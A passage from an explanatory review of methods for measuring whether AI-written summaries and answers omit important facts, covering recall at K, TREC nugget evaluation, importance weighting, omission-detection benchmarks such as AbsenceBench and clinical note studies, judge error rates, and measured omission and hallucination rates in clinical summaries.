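F1 at *K* = 2*S* ÷ (*N* + *K*).

Until the text has *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than *S* ÷ (*N* + *K*), which is half the current F1. For the text with 32 correct claims, that threshold is one in three. Adding a claim that is probably wrong can therefore raise the expected F1 at *K*, whereas scoring by precision alone favors deleting doubtful claims. Once the text has *K* supported claims, adding more can change only precision.

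The result also depends on *K*, which has no natural value. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of verifiable claims in the answers of all the models they tested. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary user requests to ChatGPT. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 64 for LongFact. An answer with 32 supported claims and no errors would therefore have an F1 of 1.0 at *K* = 32 and 0.67 at *K* = 64.

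Because *K* is set from the models' own answers, each model's score depends on which other models are in the test. If an evaluator adds a few wordy models, the median may rise and every other model's recall may fall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers and penalises short ones that are to the point. The newer of two GPT-3.5 versions averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while the older one averaged 16.0 and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers.

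Recall at *K* also doesn't identify which facts are missing, as Dejl and colleagues point out. If a text has a recall of 0.5 at *K* = 64, it needs 32 more supported claims to reach full recall, but any 32 would count, even if they left out the fact that the reader most needs.

Li and colleagues use *K* to evaluate finished models but train them with a list of facts. They ask the untrained model each question eight times, extract the claims from all eight answers and check them against Wikipedia. This leaves about 35 to 38 supported claims per question, which they cut to a checklist of 10 or 11 by removing duplicates and unimportant items. Training then rewards the model for covering the checklist. Nobody has to write the list, and Wikipedia supports every item on it. But the checklist can't include a fact that the model left out of all eight answers, so a full score shows only that the model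 reliably states what it could already produce.

### Nuggets

Since 2003, search researchers have used short lists of key facts, which they call nuggets. The method comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor reads the relevant documents for a question and writes down the facts that belong in an answer. The assessor then marks each fact as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

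Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated this with a system called AutoNuggetizer. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in turn and keeps updating a list of at most 30 nuggets of up to 12 words each. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the system keeps the 20 most important. To score an answer, GPT-4o decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score counts only full support and only vital nuggets:

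Strict vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports ÷ all vital nuggets

One of Pradeep and colleagues' questions is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European traders shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic. The paper prints five sample nuggets from the automatic list and five from a list that a NIST assessor had edited. GPT-4o labeled two of the four vital nuggets in the first sample as fully supported by an answer, a recall of 0.5. The second sample has only one vital nugget, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders. The assessor found it in the same answer, so recall is 1.0. The full lists are longer, but the example shows how much recall depends on which facts the list's maker considers vital.

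NIST assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write a list of facts by hand, but only about an hour to edit an automatic one. Pradeep and colleagues compared how automatic and human scores ranked 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the overall rankings, tau was 0.89 when assessors had edited the automatic lists and checked the answers, and 0.73 when the lists were written by hand.

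For individual questions, agreement was much weaker, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the lists and the measure. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version can compare systems but is inadequate for diagnosing single answers, which is what a hospital would need when checking whether one particular summary is complete. When people edited the lists and GPT-4o only checked the answers, average agreement on strict vital recall for individual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

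GPT-4o also produced longer lists, with about 18 nuggets per question compared with about 14 on the human and edited lists, and labelled a larger share of the nuggets vital. It was stricter in checking answers, finding full support for 27.2% of the nuggets on the edited lists, while assessors found full support for 35.6% of the same nuggets. Strict recall is therefore likely to be lower when a model checks the answers than when a person does.

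The 2025 TREC evaluation kept strict vital recall. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models now draft the nuggets, GPT-4.1 merges the drafts, and NIST assessors edit the results. The requests are longer, so the organisers also split each one into sub-topics. A sub-topic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. In the paper's example, which has five nuggets about sport and society, the answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets, for a recall of 0.33, but covers two of the four sub-topics, for a coverage of 0.50.

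*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) adds the condition that a sentence covers a nugget only if the documents it cites support the sentence. A report can therefore contain a key fact and still lose recall because the citation is wrong. The track's F1 score combines nugget coverage with how well citations support sentences, so one bad citation can lower both.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out another weakness of lists written by language models. A capable system can reproduce or approximate the nuggets, even if people filtered them afterwards. It could then write a sentence for each nugget it guesses, and its recall would rise because it resembles the model that made the list, whether or not its text gives readers what they need. Studying this problem required nuggets that no model had influenced, and the paper found only one public collection for retrieval-based answers with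 a fully manual list.

### Weighting facts by importance

A good summary leaves things out on purpose. Scoring it against a list of every fact in the source counts each deliberate omission as an error. Even with a shorter list, a missing diagnosis and a missing appointment time count equally. The usual response is to weight facts by importance, so that omitting a minor fact lowers the score only slightly.

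The vital and okay labels are a simple form of weighting, in which strict vital recall gives okay nuggets no weight at all. Jafari and colleagues use a finer scale. A judge rates each listed fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add the two, with the option of giving one more influence than the other. Weighted recall is then

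total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all listed facts.

Suppose the list for a question about Marie Curie has three facts. Her discovery of radium is rated 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. Her birthplace is rated 3 for both, so its importance is 1. Her liking for cycling is rated 2 for relevance and 1 for salience, so its importance is 0.25. An answer that gives only the discovery has an ordinary recall of 0.33 and a weighted recall of 2/3.25, or 0.62. An answer that gives only the birthplace and the cycling has an ordinary recall of 0.67 and a weighted recall of 0.38.

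Jafari and colleagues define this formula, but their published comparison uses the ratings to rank facts. They measured recall for the single most important fact, for the top five and for the whole list. The models covered a few highly important facts relatively well but were less reliable on the full list. An answer with low recall on a long list may therefore still contain the most important facts.

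In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such weighting helps catch serious omissions. They collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had the model make two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with that information made false. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first version lacks the opening sentence, which names the Apache, and the second begins by calling him Sioux. The table shows the average scores in percent.

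| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Precision | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single answer | Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Single answer | Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | Precision | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Recall, all nuggets | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Recall, vital nuggets | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

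Removing the key fact left precision almost unchanged. For questions with a single answer, recall fell by about a third over all nuggets and by almost half over vital nuggets. For open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, the two measures fell by similar amounts, 24% and 27%. Restricting recall to vital nuggets therefore helps most when one fact clearly matters more than the rest. Wanner and colleagues explain that in a biography it is unclear whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace should come first. The open-ended questions had nearly ten vital nuggets each, compared with about three for the others.

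The edits also removed more than one fact. Answers to single-answer questions lost about five claims on average and open-ended answers about nine, so some of the fall in recall comes from the other missing claims.

Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which flags an answer if it lacks even one vital nugget. It flagged 68% of the single-answer responses without the key fact, but also 54% of the originals. For open-ended questions, it flagged 87% of the originals. Requiring a text to contain every vital nugget would therefore reject most of these ordinary answers, at least when a model assigns the vital labels.

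Wanner and colleagues leave open how the weights should be set, and suggest that the answer may depend on users' preferences and the type of question. They tried weights that fall steadily from the first-ranked fact to the last, but consider this unrealistic in most cases because it assumes that every fact matters more than the one below it. They also describe a 2006 proposal by Lin and Demner-Fushman, in which several assessors label each nugget and its weight depends on how many call it vital.

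Medicine offers a more concrete basis, because a missing fact can change a decision. MED-OMIT (Schumacher et al., 2023), an early metric to use this idea, has a language model extract the facts from a doctor-patient conversation and find those that the summary omits. It estimates the importance of each omitted fact by simulating its effect on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. A fact that supports or rules out one of these conditions counts as more important than one with no bearing on them.

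These weights reflect the needs of a reader making a diagnosis. A penicillin allergy may not change which conditions are likely, but a doctor prescribing an antibiotic has to know about it. A list of facts for that doctor would need different weights, even if the conversation and the summary were the same.

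## Detecting a fact that is not there

An omission leaves no statement to check, so a judge can find it only by noticing that something in the source is missing from the text. Language models have struggled with this even on simple tasks that involve no paraphrase or judgement about what matters.

### Deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Each pair averaged about 5,000 tokens in total, and a simple program could have found the deleted lines by comparing the two versions.

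Fu and colleagues scored the lists by F1, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Several models did well on number sequences, but none scored above 40.0% on pull requests.

Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which the copy contained extra lines about Harry Potter instead of gaps. The table compares their F1 scores in percent.

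| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, lines deleted | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Poems, lines added | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Code, lines deleted | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Code, lines added | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 percentage points lower on deletions than on insertions. This gap probably exaggerates the difference, because an inserted line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code, and the prompt for the poems mentioned the subject. A model could find such lines without looking at the original, whereas an invented dose in a clinical note stands out much less.

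Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' attention mechanism. For each token it produces, a model weighs the tokens in its input and draws most on the relevant ones. It can give weight to the tokens of an added line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy.

To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama. These gains fit their explanation but do not prove it, since the marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for any reader. Someone checking a real summary can't add such markers because they don't know where the gaps are.

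Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single gap in a good summary would be hard to detect. Letting the models reason before answering helped only a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. It also added about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per document.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the top four on AbsenceBench's website are still versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may do far better at spotting deleted lines. However, omissions in a summary are harder to find than deleted lines, because a summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out on purpose.

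### Clinical notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task in August 2026. Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, and had to detect that a fact was missing from the note. The experiment required notes that were certain to lack a known fact.

Such tests usually use a clinician's note as the answer key, so Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes against the consultation transcripts. The notes came from two public collections of mock consultations, one British and one American. All 98 contained at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American notes. Of all the discrepancies in the British notes, including minor ones, 56% were missing facts. Others were errors or false certainty, such as a definite diagnosis where the clinician had only said "I think".

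The 100% figure depends on how strict the audit was. In a companion study of notes from commercial AI scribes, the share with a reportable discrepancy ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the standard. Still, about a third of the discrepancies in the British notes were graded "critical".

Errors in the reference note distort any score that relies on it. If the clinician left out an allergy, a generated note can also omit it without losing recall, while one that includes it may lose precision because the reference doesn't support it. If the clinician wrote down the wrong dose, a generated note with the right dose loses recall.

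Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts instead. A model extracted the facts from each transcript without seeing any note, and three more model calls checked the list. They tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed. They then used each list to correct the clinician's note, producing a "clean" note that contained every listed fact.

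The next step was to remove one fact from the clean note, which was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a version containing one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. The main results come from 495 of these pairs.

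Fox and colleagues measured the judges in two ways. First, they counted how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting half, so that guessing gives 0.5. That comparison needs a clean version, which doesn't exist in practice, so they also measured how often a judge flagged a single note with an omission and how often it flagged a clean one (a false alarm).

The eight judge designs tested covered every combination of three choices. The judge checked either support alone or both support and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the designs.

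| Judge checks | Answer | Added or altered (0.5 = chance) | Omissions (0.5 = chance) | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

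The last design had the best score on omissions, but it flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean notes. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness caught about 40% of the omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

These judges all used the same GPT-family model, without reasoning and with short answers, as a hospital might to save money. Two of the designs showed the same difference with a Gemini model, scoring about 0.95 on added or altered statements but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better of the two flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of clean notes. The weakness at detecting omissions is therefore smaller in some models than in others.

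Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to detect than false statements. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of each kind, and did no worse on omissions.

### Why rewording the question failed

The prompt for the judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in production includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered the detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. False alarms were at 12.1% in all three versions. The replacement was the only change of wording that caught more omissions without flagging more clean notes, but the judge still scored only 0.556 on pairs.

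Other changes mostly raised or lowered how often the judge flagged anything. Adding completeness to the criteria increased both detection and false alarms, while asking for a score instead of a verdict reduced both.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, uses a language model to rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs.

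Omissions may be hard to detect because the question "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to look up. If a note says the patient takes 50 mg of a drug, the judge can search the transcript for the dose, but if the note leaves out the drug, the judge must first identify it as something to look for.

One of the prompts GEPA wrote told the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. It performed poorly at first because the experiment allowed no reasoning and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, which left no room to make the list. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt produced the best detector in the study.

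### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues had separately designed a similar pipeline. One model call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes poorly supported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The table compares the two methods on the full test set. The GEPA prompt flags any note it scores below 10 out of 10, and its figures are based on majority votes over three runs.

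| | Pipeline | GEPA prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes lacking a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Both methods do much better than the eight simple judges but still miss most omissions. The GEPA prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, but the pipeline's flags show the clinician what to add.

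Listing the facts explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, a simple judge scored 0.570 on omissions. When it received the pipeline's list of facts but still gave one overall score, it reached 0.634. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Fox and colleagues therefore attribute about a third of the gain to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts. Reasoning alone raised the simple judge to 0.670, and reasoning with the list raised it to 0.699.

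The way the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. Recall averages the verdicts over all facts, so one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the score. Clean notes scored 0.953 and notes with an omission scored 0.929. Flagging notes that scored below a threshold caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

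One objection is that the pipeline could have an unfair advantage because, like the procedure that built the benchmark, it extracts facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different extraction model, scored 0.801 on the smaller set. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which judge had given which verdict, but was also an author who had helped design the pipeline.

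The authors also have a commercial interest. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they recommend their own pipeline. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can check the results.

Neither method reliably detects an omission when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but appear as a reason for the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the GEPA prompt flagged four. Some readers would not call this an omission, but a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss the finding.

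The pipeline's average is also poor at detecting invented statements. It scored only 0.661 on pairs with added or altered content, because inventing a fact doesn't remove one from the list. A separate precision check is still necessary.

The methods behaved differently on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from commercial scribes, of which 87 had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the GEPA prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 5.2% of those that had passed the audit, so a hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes.

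### Changing the source instead of reading the summary

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to avoid searching for a gap. They change one fact in the source and measure how this affects the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" becomes "nearly two thirds". If the summary reports the original figure, it should become less probable given the altered source. If it doesn't mention the schools, its probability should hardly change.

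The measure is

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues average Δ over up to three different replacements, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. Each pair had one summary with a chosen fact and a version without it. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one with it, so 0.5 is again chance. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825. The best of eight other methods, a model trained to classify whether one text implies another, scored 0.640.

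Two controls suggest that the chosen fact matters. When each summary was paired with a change meant for a different fact, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance.

In a third control, Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded the fact without changing its meaning, and this also changed the summary's probability. When they subtracted this effect, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the best competing method, although on 76 pairs instead of 80. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, so a summary that paraphrases its source could appear to omit facts it contains.

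Someone also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method can check items on a reference list but can't produce the list. It also requires access to the probability a model assigns to each token in a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Learning what clinicians include

The OmitEHR system of Lin and colleagues chooses facts by learning from old discharge summaries which parts of a patient's record clinicians tend to include. It does this instead of using a handwritten list or relying on a language model to identify what is important, as MED-OMIT does with its simulated diagnosis.

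Lin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions. Each label recorded whether the clinician's summary stated the sentence's content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict from the record alone which sentences a clinician would include. To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses a judge to check whether the summary covers each one. Any sentence the summary doesn't cover is a candidate omission.

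On 750 new admissions, the trained model predicted inclusion with an AUROC of 0.828. Its advantage over GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.806 when asked to rate the sentences directly, is small. A model based on word frequencies scored 0.767, and ranking by sentence length scored 0.593. The labels are imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences agreed with each other on 81% of them, and with GPT-5-mini on about 70%.

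The difference was larger in a review where two clinicians independently examined the top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. The comparison system used GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
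| Candidates confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was also cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, because only 100 sentences need a language model's judgement however long the record is.

The clinicians disagreed on half of the OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them confirmed, so even experts differ on what counts as an omission. Each candidate came with an explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. The review also included no sentences known to be covered or unimportant, which could have shown how readily the clinicians confirmed a candidate.

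These figures are the precision of the flags. The review did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. OmitEHR could miss many because of its limit of 100 sentences. On average, the top 100 contained only 52% of the sentences labelled as included. Records are repetitive, though, so a fact in a low-ranked sentence may also appear in a higher-ranked one.

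A model that learns from clinicians also learns their habits. If they routinely leave out a drug's side effects, the model will rank side effects low and will not flag a summary that omits them. This is a real concern because Fox and colleagues found errors in reference notes, although those notes came from a different setting.

### A judge that finds omissions everywhere

Judges can also flag omissions where there are none. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 did this with replies from mental health chatbots. According to the paper's text, o3 caught every reply with an omission, but only 18.6% of the replies it flagged had one. The results table instead gives 85.6% recall and 20.2% precision.

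In both versions, o3 flags most of the replies it judges. Together, the accuracy, precision and recall in the table imply that about 18% of the tested replies had an omission, and that o3 flagged about 86% of those and 76% of the others. A judge that flagged every reply would have had 100% recall and about 18% precision, almost exactly the figures in the text.

The judge sees only the user's message and the reply, with no source document to check against as there would be for a summary, so it has to decide what a good reply would have included. In one example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or relative but doesn't mention a crisis line or professional help. Almost any reply leaves out something that might have been useful, so a judge that looks for omissions will usually find one.

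On the same chatbot data, judges were much less likely to report hallucinations than omissions. GPT-4o mini caught only 9.3% of hallucinations and o3 caught 7.6%. In both studies, most judges flagged texts with and without an omission at fairly similar rates, but those rates were low for some judges and high for others, so under-reporting does not fully explain why omissions are hard to detect.

Hussain and colleagues got better-balanced results by having language models rate features of each reply, such as relevance and professional tone, and training a conventional classifier on the ratings. The classifier's F1 on omissions was 0.637. However, their reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half the replies in this test had an omission, and flagging every reply in such a set would give an F1 of 0.67.

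### How the judge's errors affect recall and F1

Automatic recall depends on a judge's decisions about which facts a text lacks, so it inherits the judge's mistakes. Let *R* be the true recall of a text, *d* the share of omitted facts that the judge reports as missing, and *e* the share of conveyed facts that it wrongly reports as missing. The judge then credits the text with the conveyed facts it recognises and the omitted facts it overlooks:

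Measured recall = *R*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *d*) = (1 − *d*) + *R*(*d* − *e*)

A perfect judge has *d* = 1 and *e* = 0, so measured recall equals *R*. If *d* and *e* are equal, every text gets the same measured recall, whatever it leaves out.

Suppose a judge notices only one in four omitted facts and never reports a conveyed fact as missing. Suppose also that precision is measured correctly. The table applies these assumptions to the three summaries from the first section.

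| Summary | Precision | True recall | Measured recall | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The ranking reverses, and Summary A, which omits six of the ten important facts, moves from last place to first. The judge misses most omissions, so all three recall scores are high and close together, and precision determines the ranking. F1 is then higher for summaries that include less, which recall was supposed to prevent.

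A judge that reports too many omissions also makes texts hard to tell apart, but it gives them all low scores. At the rates implied for o3 on single facts (*d* = 0.86 and *e* = 0.76), measured recall would be 0.14 for a text that conveyed nothing on the list and 0.24 for one that conveyed everything.

These examples treat *d* and *e* as rates for single facts, while Fox and colleagues and Hussain and colleagues measured how often judges flag whole notes or replies. A judge that checks each listed fact separately should do better than one that is asked what is missing. An evaluator can estimate both rates by deleting known facts from a sample of texts, and then solve the equation for *R*:

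*R* = (measured recall − 1 + *d*) ÷ (*d* − *e*)

The correction is reliable only if the judge detects omissions fairly well. When *d* and *e* are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies any error in the estimates.

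## How often clinical summaries invent and how often they omit

The judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions, so the best evidence on how often each error occurs comes from studies in which clinicians compared summaries with their sources by hand. Most of these studies found more omissions than hallucinations. The reported rates vary from about 1% to over 80%, mainly because the studies count different things.

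### Errors per sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, each of which produced notes on 25 mock consultations, 450 notes in total. GPT-4 wrote almost all of them. Fifty doctors checked the notes on CREOLA, a platform that Asgari and colleagues built for the purpose. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

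The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
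| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Doctors found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, with an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. The omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and the transcripts have nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

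The 3.45% omission rate is a share of all 49,590 transcript sentences. Recall is calculated over only the relevant ones, so it can't be found by subtracting 3.45% from 100%. If one transcript sentence in five was relevant, the notes omitted about 17% of the relevant ones, and recall was about 83%.

The overall rates combine results from very different experiments. One started from a deliberately bad note to see whether a second pass could repair it. In another, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

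Changing the prompt could reduce both errors or increase both. The table shows three of the experiments, with 25 notes in each.

| How GPT-4 wrote the notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

Under the revised prompt, the model had to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. It also had to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show which changes helped.

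Hallucinations and omissions were both much more common when the model extracted the facts before writing the note, although a similar step helped judges find omissions. The errors may have increased because the model wrote from its own list of facts, so any mistake in the list could carry over into the note.

The counts are small and come from one older model, and the prompts may be overfitted to the 25 consultations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which had used the earliest prompts in its product.

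### Errors per summary

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted summaries with at least one error. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise the doctor's notes from 100 randomly selected visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary, and a senior physician decided any case they could not agree on.

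| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy (contradicts the note) | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination (adds to the note) | 42% | 64% |
| An omission of relevant information | 47% | 50% |
| No error | 33% | 10% |

In GPT-4's summaries, neither omissions nor unsupported claims (hallucinations or contradictions) were clearly more common. Omissions seem slightly more common than hallucinations alone, but Williams and colleagues count contradictions separately. Between 42% and 52% of the summaries had a hallucination or a contradiction, depending on how many had both. In GPT-3.5's summaries, unsupported claims were more common than omissions.

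The newer model improved almost entirely in precision. It made far fewer unsupported claims, but the share of summaries with an omission barely fell. GPT-4's summaries were also shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with about 370.

Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 15 filled in identifying details that the hospital had removed from the notes. A hospital using the model on its own complete notes would not have this problem. The next most common kind of hallucination, with 11 cases, was specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. The most common omissions were abnormal examination findings, such as a heart murmur.

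In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) collected ratings instead of counting errors. GPT-4o summarised 31 calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. Two of seven residents listened to each call and rated its summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. "Thorough" and "hallucination free" had the lowest average ratings, both 4.4, while "useful" averaged 4.8.

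In their comments, the raters described more omissions than factual mistakes. The missing details included laboratory tests, relevant history and examination findings. But the raters often praised the summaries for leaving out parts of the call that the receiving team did not need. Wrenn and colleagues could not tell whether the lower score for thoroughness reflected a real loss of information or the limits of a short summary.

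The hallucination score is also hard to interpret because it counts clinically reasonable inferences along with clear errors. In one call, the doctors mentioned a history of cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Raters marked such inferences as hallucinations because nobody had stated them. Other hallucinations were clear errors, such as recording a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

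The two raters of a summary often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Audits of AI scribes

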